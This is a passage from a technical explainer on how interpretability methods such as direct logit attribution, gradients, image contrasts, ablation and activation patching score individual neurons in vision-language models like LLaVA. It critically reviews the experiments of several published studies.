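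A neuron that adds 1 to the logit of "dog" and nothing to any other logit always has a DLA score of 1 for "dog". If "dog" has a probability of 1% at that layer, the neuron raises it to 2.7%, and the log probability rises by 0.98. If "dog" is already at 90%, the neuron raises it to 96%, and the log probability rises by only 0.07. The increase in plain probability is larger in the second case (6.1 percentage points, against 1.7 in the first). This may be why, in Llama-7B, ranking by the increase in probability selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31, while ranking by the increase in log probability also selected some from as low as layer 17.

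The unembedding may not give meaningful probabilities for $x$, because later layers haven't acted on it yet. The published formula also omits the final rescaling, which matters more here than in DLA because the softmax isn't linear.

Yu and Ananiadou compared eight scores on factual questions in two text-only models. For each score, they set the parameters of the top ten feed-forward neurons to zero. In Llama-7B, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2% with their own score, to 10.0% with the increase in probability as the score, and to 10.8% with a score they describe as similar to DLA. Removing the ten neurons with the largest activations raised it slightly, to 22.9%. In GPT2-large, the probability fell from 7.1% to 3.4% with their score and to 3.6% with the DLA-like score.

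The advantage over the DLA-like score is modest. Unlike plain DLA, that score applies a softmax to the neuron's vector alone, which cancels any shift common to all tokens. The test therefore doesn't show how much worse Pan and colleagues' uncentred version would perform.

### Comparing pictures with and without the concept

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, start from pictures instead of a word. They generate the pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, from sentences that mention the concept. The generator's attention maps show which parts of each picture relate most to the concept word, and a clustering step turns each map into a mask of patches. The captioning model then describes each picture twice, once intact and once with random noise in place of the masked patches. The noise replaces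 the patches inside the image encoder, just after the encoder has turned them into vectors.

For each neuron, Wang and colleagues average the activation over all the tokens of each caption and subtract:

$$\Delta_{\ell,i} = \operatorname{mean}_j\, a_{\ell,i}[j] \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_j\, a'_{\ell,i}[j] .$$

The first average is for the intact picture and the second is for the noisy one, and $j$ indexes the generated tokens. For each picture, they keep the 100 neurons with the largest difference. To get a neuron's final score, they multiply the share of pictures in which it makes this list by the square root of its average difference in those pictures, then rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. This gives consistency a lot of weight. Before rescaling, a neuron that makes the list in 90% of pictures with an average difference of 1 scores 0.9, while one that makes it in 10% with an average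 difference of 16 scores 0.4.

No step needs a vocabulary token, so the method works for "fire hydrant" as well as for "dog". But it measures only a neuron's response to the concept. The formula contains neither the write vector nor the logits, so a neuron that lowers the logit of "dog" whenever a dog appears can rank first.

The neuron may be responding to the model's own caption rather than to the picture. In one example, LLaVA-NeXT describes a dog swimming in the water, but when noise replaces the dog's patches, it describes water with ripples. Only the first caption contains the word "dog", so a neuron that becomes active once the model has written "dog", whatever the picture shows, would score high. Running both versions of the picture with the same fixed caption would separate responses to the picture from responses to the caption.

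Noise can also change activations for reasons unrelated to the concept. As a check, Wang and colleagues scattered the same amount of noise at random over the picture. This hardly changed the match between picture and concept word, measured by CLIPScore, whereas noise on the concept's patches reduced it substantially, which supports the masks. They didn't use the random noise to correct the neuron scores, though it would have worked well for that.

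They tested the method on LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, and on Janus-Pro, a model that generates images as well as text. Like Pan and colleagues, they compared the tokens the selected neurons promote with the concept word. LaBSE, the third measure in the table, compares the meanings of texts across languages.

| Model and measure | Image contrast | DLA | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, BERTScore | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.533 |
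| LLaVA-NeXT, MoverScore | 0.652 | 0.649 | 0.641 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, LaBSE | 0.406 | 0.400 | 0.376 |
| Janus-Pro, BERTScore | 0.534 | 0.530 | 0.527 |
| Janus-Pro, MoverScore | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.638 |
| Janus-Pro, LaBSE | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.354 |

The differences are tiny, and on MoverScore in Janus-Pro the order reverses. But the contrast method doesn't use write vectors to rank neurons, so its result doesn't simply follow from how it ranks them. DLA has an advantage on this test but barely benefits from it. The gap between DLA and the gradient method was much larger in Pan and colleagues' LLaVA results, probably in part because Wang and colleagues scored only neurons with readable token lists, which removes many of the gradient method's worst choices. Wang and colleagues also describe their gradient baseline as the gradient alone, not multiplied by the neuron's value, so it may not be quite the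 same score.

For concepts of more than one token, the contrast method's BERTScore drops to 0.411 in LLaVA-NeXT and 0.393 in Janus-Pro, with no scores from other methods for comparison. The examples are still plausible. For "traffic light", the top three neurons in LLaVA-NeXT promote "sign", "exit" and a set of colours ("blue", "yellow", "red", "green"), and no single token would have led to all three.

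A separate test used photographs in which the objects were outlined. Wang and colleagues took the selected neurons' activations at the image patches, kept the areas of highest activation, and measured their overlap with the object as the shared area divided by the total area covered by either. Over eight concepts, with 20 photographs each, the contrast method's neurons matched the objects more accurately than those of the other two methods. For a chair in one photograph, the overlap was 0.52 for the contrast method, 0.31 for DLA and 0.34 for the gradient method. This is better evidence than the token lists, because the contrast method ranks neurons by their activations at caption tokens, while the test uses their activations at image patches. The comparison isn't entirely even, since Wang and colleagues weighted the contrast method's neurons by their final scores but took a plain average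 for the others. The test also doesn't show that neurons that respond to chairs affect the model's output of the word "chair".

They report that setting fewer than 1% of neurons to zero lowered performance on a set of questions about images by around 10%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons made a negligible difference. The selected neurons included a second group, chosen for question words such as "where" and "how many", so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the concept neurons. Amplifying only the concept neurons barely raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on another set, from 58.85% to 58.92%.

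### Three answers for "kite"

Wang and colleagues also list the top neuron from each method for "kite". Each of the three methods ranks a different neuron first, in both LLaVA-NeXT and Janus-Pro.

| Model | Method | Top neuron | Most favoured tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | Gradient | L4.U8572 | "flag", "flags", "Flag", "emo" |
| LLaVA-NeXT | DLA | L31.U2611 | "k", "children" (twice), "Children" |
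| LLaVA-NeXT | Image contrast | L21.U7551 | "flight", "flying", "fly" (twice) |
| Janus-Pro | Gradient | L6.U2778 | "Content", "Mut", "hi", "Alliance" |
| Janus-Pro | DLA | L29.U6369 | two Chinese words for dancing, "dance", "Dance" |
| Janus-Pro | Image contrast | L28.U3371 | "fly", "Fly" (twice), "flying" |

None of the six neurons has "kite" among its four most favoured tokens. The contrast method's choices make the most sense to a human reader, since kites fly, but they would also fit birds and aeroplanes. Wang and colleagues found that related concepts tend to produce similar rankings.

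In LLaVA-NeXT, the neurons' layers fit what each score measures. The language model has 32 layers, numbered from 0. L4.U8572 can strongly affect the output through the 27 layers after it, and the gradient includes all of those effects. L31.U2611 is in the last layer, so it influences the next word only directly, and DLA captures that influence. L21.U7551 responds to the kite or to the caption about it, but the contrast score does not measure the neuron's effect on the output.

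The neuron that DLA picks for "kite" favours "k" among other tokens, which is suspicious. Wang and colleagues give "kite" as a single-token concept, but one would expect a neuron to favour "k" if the model split the word after its first letter. The neuron may also just favour words that appear in captions about kites, such as "children".

An early neuron that detects flag-like shapes, a middle one that responds to flying things and a late one that pushes toward "k" could all take part in producing the word "kite", so the example doesn't show that two of the three methods have failed. But it would be misleading to report any of them as *the* kite neuron without naming the score. This is also only one example, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much the longer lists overlap, so the three methods could rank different neurons first and still share most of their top hundred.

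### Removing the object and then checking the gradient

*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* selects only neurons that respond to a concept, as measured by an image contrast, and also matter for a word, as measured by a gradient. The study used MiniGPT-4, which joins an image encoder to the 7B version of Llama 2.

The first stage removes the object by inpainting, which fills the gap to match the surroundings, so a picture of a bear on a rock becomes a picture of the rock alone. This disturbs the picture less than noise does. A neuron passes if its activation on at least one image token is higher in the original than in the edited picture by more than a threshold. The second stage computes activation times gradient for the word's logit, as Schwettmann and colleagues do, and a neuron passes if this score exceeds a threshold on at least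 one image token. The neurons that pass both stages respond to the object and, to first order, affect the word's logit. For "bicycle", they include L20.U17, whose top tokens are "cy", "bi" and "cycle".

The researchers chose both thresholds by hand for each case. The first ranged from 0.8 to 2.5 and the second from 0 to 0.002. They also used only pictures in which inpainting removed nothing but the target and made the word disappear from the caption. These conditions favoured the method, and its performance on a cluttered street scene is unknown.

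They tested the neurons by adding random noise to their activations at all image positions and generating new captions. Adding noise to a good set should remove the target word from captions of pictures that contain the object (suppression) and keep the words for other objects (retention). The sets from the gradient method and DLA were the same size. The averages over 30 kinds of object were as follows.

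| Method | Suppression | Retention | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage filter | 0.771 | 0.696 | 0.734 |
| Gradient | 0.746 | 0.374 | 0.560 |
| DLA | 0.372 | 0.735 | 0.554 |

The noise had a standard deviation of 40, 80 or 120, which is very large in a model where an activation difference of 1 or 2 was enough to pass the first filter. When noise was added to the gradient method's neurons, the caption for the bear became a long run of the letter R. That counts as successful suppression, and only the low retention score shows that something else went wrong. The two-stage filter did better, because its caption was inaccurate but still readable, describing a "large, dark-haired man" on the same rocky outcropping.

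The DLA result provides little evidence about the method. The study averaged the DLA scores over the image positions, whereas Pan and colleagues use the last position, and the neurons it selected clustered in the final layer. What a final-layer neuron writes at an image position can't affect the caption, because no later attention layer can carry it to the position where the model predicts the next word. Adding noise to such a neuron at the image positions therefore leaves every caption unchanged, which produces low suppression and high retention whatever the neuron encodes. The study interprets the low suppression as a sign that DLA's neurons aren't strongly related to any specific knowledge, but its test couldn't have detected such a relation in the final layer. A fair test would add the noise at the last position or at all positions.

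The comparison between the two-stage filter and the gradient method doesn't have this flaw, so the large difference in retention does suggest that the image contrast removes many generally important neurons. The study's layer counts are also useful because they come from a single model. The gradient method selected neurons mostly in earlier layers, the two-stage filter in the middle and later ones, and DLA in the last. The order was the same for "kite".

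### Pooling activations over many tokens

Any score that uses image positions has to pool several hundred numbers per neuron into one. *MINER* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of doing this. It ranks neurons in Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio for a whole modality, such as images or text, rather than for a concept such as "dog", but the pooling problem is the same.

The method groups the input tokens by modality and computes five numbers for each neuron and group: the share of tokens on which the activation is positive, the mean activation, the maximum activation, and two averages weighted by attention (one by the attention tokens give, the other by the attention they receive). The neuron's score for that modality on one example is a weighted sum of these five numbers, and its final score is the sum over all examples.

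The choice among the five can reverse a ranking. Suppose one neuron has activations of 8, 0, 0 and 0 on four image tokens and another has 1, 1, 1 and 1. The first neuron ranks higher by mean (2 against 1) and by maximum (8 against 1), but the second ranks higher by share of positive activations (100% against 25%). The first pattern is the relevant one for a small dog in a large photograph, and counting positive activations would miss it.

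Setting the selected 2% of neurons to zero lowered Qwen2-VL's average score on four tasks from 0.56 to as little as 0.24, whereas zeroing a random 2% had no effect. The method therefore finds neurons the model depends on, but how it does so is less clear. In one comparison, the model scored about 0.90 before any masking. Masking neurons chosen by the mean alone lowered this to 0.89, by the maximum alone to 0.85, and by an equal mix of the two to 0.17, but an equal mix of all five numbers left it at 0.90. Selecting neurons on more data didn't reliably help either. The four-task average fell to 0.25 with neurons selected on a set of video questions, but only to 0.46 with neurons selected on all four datasets together. Because the results vary so much with the numbers combined and the data used, the method needs to be tested again in each new setting.

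### Following the pathway into a neuron

The gradient adds up all the routes from a neuron to the word without separating them. Two other methods examine particular links.

Yu and Ananiadou work backwards from the neurons that write toward the word, which they call value neurons. A value neuron becomes active when the residual stream matches its input weights $k_i$. An earlier neuron $j$ adds $a_j w_j$ to that stream, so its contribution to activating the value neuron is approximately

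$$q_{j\to i} = a_j\,(w_j\cdot k_i).$$

Earlier neurons with high values are called "query neurons", and they may write nothing toward the word directly. The formula has a single set of input weights, whereas neurons in Llama-type models have two. It also covers only one link in the chain. Yu and Ananiadou found that the chain typically has more links in the two text-only models, where feed-forward neurons in shallow and middle layers activate parts of the attention layers, which then activate the value neurons.

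In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) score neurons based on the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that feed them. Their method, HONES, first looks for the heads a task depends on by replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measuring how much the model's performance drops. It then computes a DLA score for every neuron at the last input token, using the average of the unembedding rows for all the tokens in the correct answer instead of a single token's row. For captions, the average gives more weight to rare words, so "dog" counts more than "the".

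Finally, HONES replaces the important heads one at a time and records how much each neuron's score falls:

$$I_{\ell,i}=\sum_{h}\omega_h\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\;c_{\ell,i}-c^{(h)}_{\ell,i}\big)\Big].$$

Here $c^{(h)}$ is the neuron's score after head $h$ is replaced, $\omega_h$ is the head's share of the total importance, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over examples. Since the projection is fixed, the fall in the score equals the fall in the activation multiplied by the projection. The top neurons are those that promote the answer *because of* the important heads' outputs.

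This can change a ranking considerably. Suppose removing the head lowers one neuron's DLA score from 2.0 to 1.9 and another's from 0.8 to 0.1. DLA ranks the first neuron higher, but HONES ranks the second higher because its score falls by 0.7 rather than 0.1. The first may be a generally active neuron like L39.U212, which would write much the same without the information from the picture.

Replacing a head can't change neurons in earlier layers, so the formula gives a score of exactly zero to any neuron in a layer before all the important heads, even one that supplies the information those heads carry. The formula also discards negative values before averaging, so random variation raises the score. A neuron whose score falls by 1 on half the examples and rises by 1 on the other half has an average change of zero but gets a HONES score of 0.5. For captions, the target represents the whole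 caption, but the activation comes from the moment before its first word, which may well be "A".

Wang, Hu and Jiang tested HONES on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL with four tasks: answering questions about images, reading text in images, captioning, and matching images with text. They report that HONES was better than existing methods at identifying the neurons each task depends on, in both models and on all four tasks. The formula could also take a concept such as "dog" as its target, but these results for tasks don't establish that HONES can find the neurons for a concept.

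They also describe the method as needing little compute, because it takes only a fixed number of extra runs once the important heads are known. Finding those heads takes more compute, because the procedure tests each of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads on a whole set of examples.

### The methods side by side

The third column of the table is about a neuron's own influence through later layers. "Forward" means a run of the model on an input, and "backward" means the pass that computes gradients.

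| Method | Passes needed | Includes the neuron's indirect effects? | Needs a vocabulary token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA (Pan and colleagues) | One forward | No | Yes |
| Activation times gradient (Schwettmann and colleagues) | One forward and one backward per word | Yes, to first order | Yes |
| Log-probability increase (Yu and Ananiadou) | One forward | No; the query-neuron step adds one link | Yes |
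| Image contrast (Wang and colleagues) | Two captions per picture; about 17 minutes per concept for 200 pictures on one consumer graphics card, including making the pictures | No; measures response only | No |
| Two-stage filter (*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons*) | Two forward and one backward per picture | Yes, to first order, in the second stage | Yes |
| Pooled activations (Huang and colleagues) | One forward per example | No; measures response only | No |
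| HONES (Wang, Hu and Jiang) | One run per head and example to find the heads, then one forward per important head and example, plus one unmodified | No; includes the effect of heads on the neuron | Yes, one or more |

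## How ablation and activation patching score a neuron

Ablation and activation patching replace a neuron's activation with another value, run the model again and measure how the output changes. This change includes the neuron's direct effect and its effects through later layers, and the method works even when those effects are large. The score depends on the replacement value and the output metric.

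### Changing one activation

Suppose LLaVA has written "a large, fluffy white" and is about to write "dog". A researcher runs the model on the photograph and this text and records the output. The second run uses the same photograph and text, but the researcher replaces one neuron's activation $a$ with another value $\tilde a$. Everything downstream of the neuron then responds to the change. If $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the logit of "dog", the neuron's score is

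$$E = m(a) - m(\tilde a).$$

A positive score means that the neuron's normal activation supports the word.

Both runs need the same text up to the scored word. If the model writes a new caption in the second run, it may begin with "a small puppy", leaving no position at which to compare the logits of "dog".

The researcher must also decide where in the sequence to replace the activation. Replacing it only at the last position tests the same activation that direct logit attribution uses. Replacing it at every position also removes what the neuron writes at the image patches, which can affect the predicted word through attention, so a neuron can score high in one test and near zero in the other.

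### What replaces the activation

*Zero ablation* sets $\tilde a = 0$, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. This treats zero as neutral, which is reasonable for a neuron whose gate is usually almost closed. But some neurons are active on every input, so later layers were trained with their contribution always present. The damage from removing it may then be a poor measure of what the neuron does on this particular picture.

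*Mean ablation* replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. This keeps whatever the neuron contributes to every input and removes only what is specific to this one. The average may still be a value the neuron never takes. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 8 on one picture in ten and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.8. The result also depends on the reference set. If the set contains only pictures of dogs, mean ablation leaves most of a dog neuron's contribution in place.

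*Resample ablation* replaces the neuron's value with its value on another input, chosen at random, and usually averages the result over many draws. Each replacement is a value the neuron really takes, but the combination can still be abnormal because all the other neurons keep their values for the dog.

In *activation patching*, the researcher chooses the other input deliberately, such as a picture of a goat in the same setting. The score then measures what the neuron contributes to "dog" when the alternative is a goat, so a neuron that responds equally to any furry animal scores zero.

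The choice can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example with two neurons. Each has a projection of 0.5 on "dog" and no effects through later layers, and the example omits the final rescaling.

| | Activation on the dog | Average activation | Activation on the goat | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Patching from the goat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generally active neuron | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
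| Dog neuron | 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Zero ablation ranks the generally active neuron first, but the other two methods rank the dog neuron first. Resampling would agree with mean ablation on average here because the effects are linear. DLA gives the same scores as zero ablation in this example, so it also scores generally active neurons too highly.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations and advises trying a range of contrasting inputs. It also distinguishes two directions of patching. Putting the goat value into the dog run tests whether the neuron's normal activation is necessary for "dog", while putting the dog value into the goat run tests whether that value is sufficient to bring "dog" back.

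The two directions can give different results. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough to make the model write "dog". Putting the goat value into one of them in the dog run changes nothing, because the other is enough to produce the word, but putting the dog value into one of them in the goat run restores "dog". If the model needs both neurons, the goat value in either one removes the word, and the dog value in only one doesn't restore it. A single neuron among 352,256 will rarely be enough on its own, so patching dog values into the goat run usually measures how far the output moves back toward "dog".

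### Measuring the change in output

The plain logit of "dog" is one possible measure, but the difference between the logits of "dog" and "goat" is better, since it cancels any shift common to all tokens. In Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the authors recommend this measure on the basis of experiments with text-only models. They divide the change by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs:

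$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{goat}}}{LD_{\text{dog}}-LD_{\text{goat}}}.$$

Here $LD$ is the "dog" logit minus the "goat" logit. If $LD$ is 6 in the dog run and −4 in the goat run, the gap is 10. If patching one neuron's activation from the dog run into the goat run raises $LD$ from −4 to −3.5, that neuron restores 5% of the gap.

Probability is a less reliable measure, because the same change in a logit changes the probability most when it starts near 50%. A ranking that averages probability changes over pictures therefore mostly reflects the pictures on which the model was undecided. Zhang and Nanda also note that probability can miss components that lower the right answer's score. When the model is run on a picture of a goat, the probability of "dog" may already be close to 0%, so a patched neuron that lowers it further has no visible effect.

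A third option is to compare the two runs' full probability distributions, using a measure called KL divergence. This doesn't require a rival word, but it increases with any change in the output, including changes unrelated to dogs.

The crudest measure is whether the new caption still contains the word. Users would notice this change, but it only happens when another word's logit exceeds that of "dog". Changing a single neuron usually doesn't shift the logits enough for that, so nearly all neurons would tie at zero. The measure also counts a switch from "man" to "person" as a complete loss of the concept. It is more useful for checking a set of neurons than for ranking individual ones.

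### Choosing a contrasting picture

To make a contrasting picture, researchers can add noise to the original, mask the object, or use a second picture that differs in one thing. The best comparison of noise with replacement comes from text-only models. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the name by adding strong noise to its token vectors or by replacing it with a similar name, such as "The Colosseum", and then restored the original activations in groups of five adjacent feed-forward layers. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was much weaker with replacement. Across several group sizes, the peak with noise was two to five times as high.

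On a different task in GPT-2 Small, a smaller model, noise and replacement also identified different attention heads as important, whichever output measure Zhang and Nanda used. Under noise, one head appeared to harm performance, although earlier research had found that it helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda suspect, on evidence they call tentative, that noise produces inputs unlike those the model normally processes and so disrupts the mechanism they want to study. However, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

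Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, applied replacement to images. They paired photographs that differ in one labelled element, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, and asked the model to choose between the two. The logit difference compares the right answer with the wrong one. They tested LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP, an older image-and-text model, and patched whole layers and attention heads rather than neurons.

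With matched pairs, patching feed-forward layers had large effects in the early and middle layers, but with noisy images only the last layer stood out. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because other research has found middle layers to be important. That argument is weaker than it looks, since a different method could give a different answer and still be right. Their results with Stable Diffusion are more convincing. Pairs made by regenerating part of a photograph gave much the same pattern in BLIP as pairs of real photographs. They also reject masking because it creates unnatural pictures.

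Even when matched, two real photographs of animals on grass differ in lighting, background and framing, and a neuron that responds to any of these can get a score. The animals may also be in different places, so the activation at a given patch can come from the puppy in one picture and the grass in the other. Patching at text positions avoids this second problem. Generated pairs can keep everything except the concept the same, but the generator sometimes adds flaws, such as extra fingers on a hand. None of these studies shows how much a ranking of single neurons would change with the type of contrast, but the results for whole layers changed enough that relying on one type seems unwise.

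### One run per neuron

Scoring every neuron in the 7B LLaVA-1.5 this way takes about 352,000 runs for one word in one picture. At a twentieth of a second per run, that is nearly five hours. A thousand pictures would take more than six months on the same hardware. Replacing the activation separately at each of several hundred image positions would take several hundred times as long.

Each rerun can reuse stored outputs from the layers below the neuron, because the replacement doesn't change them. If the replacement is only at the last position, the earlier positions don't change either, so each rerun has to compute only the last one. This second shortcut isn't available for neurons at the image patches, where much of the early processing of the picture takes place.

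*Attribution patching* estimates all the scores at once. It uses the same straight-line extrapolation as activation times gradient, but toward the replacement value instead of zero:

$$\hat E = (a-\tilde a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

If the replacement covers several positions, the total estimate is the sum of the estimates for each position. The method needs one run on the dog, one on the goat and one backward pass, however many neurons there are.

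The estimate fails when the response to the change is far from linear. Attention is a likely place for this because of its softmax. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between a patch showing the dog and one other patch, and the dog patch's logit is 6 higher, which gives it 99.8% of the attention. If the replacement lowers this difference by 8, the dog patch's share drops to 12%. But the softmax curve is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a drop only to 97.8%. A neuron that controls where the head attends could therefore be essential to the caption and still get a score near zero.

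The estimate can also fail when large effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the logit of "dog" by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a total of 0.2. If the estimate overstates the second effect by 15%, the estimated total is −0.07, which has the wrong sign.

Both failures can hide important neurons. Researchers can reduce the first by averaging the gradient over several values between $a$ and $\tilde a$, which takes several times as much compute. They can also use the estimate to shortlist neurons and then actually patch them. A few hundred reruns take little compute, but they can't recover a neuron that was left off the shortlist.

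### What the noise test shows

Pan and colleagues' main test of causal effects combines ideas from ablation and changing the model's weights. For each noun in a LLaVA caption, they took the five neurons with the highest contribution scores, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every entry of those neurons' write vectors, and generated a new caption. For comparison, they did the same with five randomly chosen neurons.

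One of their photographs shows a tree with branches and leaves against a blue sky. Adding noise to the neurons for "sky" produced a caption about a tree, possibly a palm, that didn't mention the sky. Noise in the neurons for "leaves" produced a caption that didn't mention leaves and placed the tree near "Homosassa, Florida". Noise in the neurons for "tree" made the model repeat phrases about "Hamon's Garden", and noise in those for "branches" made it write a string of meaningless fragments. Noise in the five random neurons left the caption unchanged.

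The published examples cover 22 nouns in five photographs. The targeted noun disappears in 18 of the 22 new captions (82%), counting singular and plural as the same word. "Building", "village" and "street" survive, as does "tree" in one of its three tests. The other nouns that Pan and colleagues tested in the same photographs disappear in 33 of 76 cases (43%) when they are not the target. The noise therefore removes the targeted noun more often than the others, but it also changes much of the rest of the caption. Targeting "hat", for example, also turned the man into a "person".

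The size of the noise explains much of this. A write vector in this model has 5,120 entries, so the noise vector has a length of about

$$0.5\times\sqrt{5120}\approx 36.$$

Pan and colleagues don't report the length of the original write vectors. If the weights are typically about 0.02 in size, each vector would be about 1.4 long, and the noise would be about 25 times as long. The neuron would then keep its old activation but write an almost entirely random vector.

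Let $\varepsilon$ be the noise vector. Leaving out the final rescaling, the neuron's contribution to a token's logit becomes

$$a\,(w+\varepsilon)\cdot u_t = a\,(w\cdot u_t) + a\,(\varepsilon\cdot u_t).$$

The first term is the old contribution score, unchanged. The second is random, with mean zero and standard deviation $0.5\,|a|\,\lVert u_t\rVert$. The noise therefore leaves the push toward "tree" in place while randomly raising or lowering each of the 32,000 logits. The largest increase is about four standard deviations, so "tree" can disappear just because an unrelated token overtakes it.

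The random term also doesn't contain $w$, so adding noise to two neurons with the same activation does the same direct damage on average, whether they write toward "tree" or toward punctuation. If a neuron's activation is near zero, the noise does almost no direct damage, no matter how large it is. Most of LLaVA's 553,000 neurons are probably close to inactive at any given position, so five random ones are a very weak control. The unchanged captions show that noise in inactive neurons is harmless, which the formula already implies.

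A better control would match the activations. It would pair each of the top five neurons with another in the same layer that has about the same activation just before "tree" but a contribution score for "tree" near zero. Matching activations elsewhere in the sequence would also help, since the altered weights affect every position. If noise in the matched neurons removed "tree" just as often, the original result would depend on activity rather than on what the neurons write. Pan and colleagues don't report such a control. The gap between 82% and 43% does suggest that the top neurons are more active around their own noun than around others. Zeroing the top neurons would test more directly whether the model needs them.

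### Rewriting a neuron to change the caption

Pan and colleagues then replaced the random noise with a calculated change. They adjusted the write vectors of the top five neurons for "cat" to favour "monkey" instead, and LLaVA's caption changed from a white cat sleeping in a tree to a white monkey sleeping in a tree. The same method produced captions describing a white clock and a white iPhone, each on a tree stump.

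These results look like strong evidence that the neurons represent the cat, but the mathematics of the edit points to a simpler explanation. Let $u_0$ be the unembedding row for "cat", $u_1$ the row for "monkey" and $\Delta w$ the change to a neuron's write vector. The method minimizes

$$a\,\big[(w+\Delta w)\cdot u_0-(w+\Delta w)\cdot u_1\big]+\beta\,\lVert\Delta w\rVert^2,$$

if one reads the penalty as the squared length of the change. Setting the derivative to zero gives

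$$\Delta w = \frac{a}{2\beta}\,(u_1-u_0).$$

Since the neuron adds $a\,\Delta w$ to the residual stream, the edit raises the logit of "monkey" relative to "cat" by

$$\frac{a^2}{2\beta}\,\lVert u_1-u_0\rVert^2 .$$

The edit's effect does not depend on the original write vector $w$. The edit works equally well on any neuron with the same activation, and doubling the activation quadruples the effect. Editing a neuron that writes punctuation, such as L39.U212, could also change "cat" to "monkey" if the neuron is active enough when the model is about to write "cat". Editing the five most active neurons should have a larger direct effect than editing the top five by contribution score. The successful edits therefore show that the top neurons are active when the model is about to write "cat", but not that they were related to cats before the edit.

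Testing the edit on other pictures is more informative. Pan and colleagues edited the neurons for "bird" on one photograph, then tested the edited model on two others. It described the bird in one as a cat or a horse, depending on the edit, but its caption for the other, a river with a waterfall, didn't change. The neurons must therefore be active for at least one other bird, and the edit doesn't put cats into every caption. This is some evidence of specificity, though from very few pictures.

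Other edited captions suggest that the neurons are also active when the model isn't about to produce the original noun. Changing "dog" to "bag" produced "a white bag bag bag", and changing "plant" to "tower" produced a caption with "tower" or "towering" six times. If the edited neurons were active only immediately before the original noun, the new word should appear once. Pan and colleagues don't report how often such repetitions occur, and they don't edit neurons with matched activations for comparison.

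### Testing neurons for one culture on another

A stronger design tests the same neurons on inputs where they should matter and on similar inputs where they shouldn't. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, did this for culture instead of objects, using multiple-choice questions about photographs from 25 cultural groups, such as when people typically eat a particular Indian sweet. All the questions were in English, so that neurons for a language wouldn't be mistaken for neurons for a culture.

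They selected neurons on about half of the questions and tested them on the rest. For each culture, they set 1% of the language model's neurons to zero, roughly 5,300 in Qwen2.5-VL, and measured accuracy on questions about that culture and about the others. If the neurons selected for Ireland are specific to it, zeroing them should lower accuracy on questions about Ireland and have little effect on the rest.

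Zhao and colleagues compared four ways of selecting neurons, all based on the firing rate $P_c$, the share of tokens in questions about culture $c$ for which the neuron's gate has a positive output. The first simply takes the neurons with the highest firing rate for the culture. The second, LAPE, first narrows the choice to frequently firing neurons whose rates are uneven across cultures. The third, MAD, uses the distance between the neuron's rate for the culture and its average rate over all cultures. The fourth, their own method ConAct, assigns each neuron to the culture with the highest rate and scores it by the lead over the runner-up:

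$$\text{ConAct} = P_{\text{highest}} - P_{\text{second highest}} .$$

None of these scores uses the model's answers on the test questions or the neuron's write vector, so selecting neurons by them doesn't guarantee a drop in accuracy. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points, first for the culture used to select the neurons and then for other cultures. The random set is the same for all cultures, so it has only one value.

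| Model | Random | Firing rate | LAPE | MAD | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.19 | +0.96 / +1.07 | +0.56 / +0.61 | −4.64 / −1.31 | −5.52 / −0.64 |
| Pangea-7B | +1.02 | +1.00 / +0.89 | −0.74 / −0.37 | −4.20 / −1.34 | −4.33 / −0.72 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −0.50 | −2.50 / −2.74 | −4.43 / −4.44 | −1.46 / −0.53 | −1.39 / −0.63 |

In Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, removing the neurons ConAct selects hurts performance on the intended culture far more than on the others. In LLaVA, removing the neurons LAPE selects causes the largest drop on the intended culture, 4.43 points against 0.50 for random neurons. It also causes a 4.44-point drop on other cultures, so these neurons matter for the task in general and aren't specific to the intended culture. A random control alone would not have shown this. Neurons chosen by the more selective methods have much smaller effects in LLaVA,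 where MAD is slightly more selective than ConAct.

Zhao and colleagues also counted how many answers changed, whether or not they had been correct. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the neurons with the highest firing rates changed 17% of the answers, even though accuracy rose by only about a point. Removal can therefore have a large effect that barely shows in accuracy, because gains and losses cancel. Removing the neurons chosen by ConAct changed 12.6% of answers for the intended culture and 4.3% for the others, while removing random neurons changed 4.7%.

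The random neurons are again a weak control, because Zhao and colleagues drew them from the whole model without matching activations. The comparison between cultures is better but still not perfectly matched, because ConAct picks neurons that fire more often for their own culture, and zeroing them removes more activity for that culture than for others. Removing the neurons selected by firing rate alone, which are the most frequently active of all, didn't lower average accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL or Pangea. Frequent firing by itself therefore doesn't explain ConAct's result in those two models, although the sizes of the activations could still differ.

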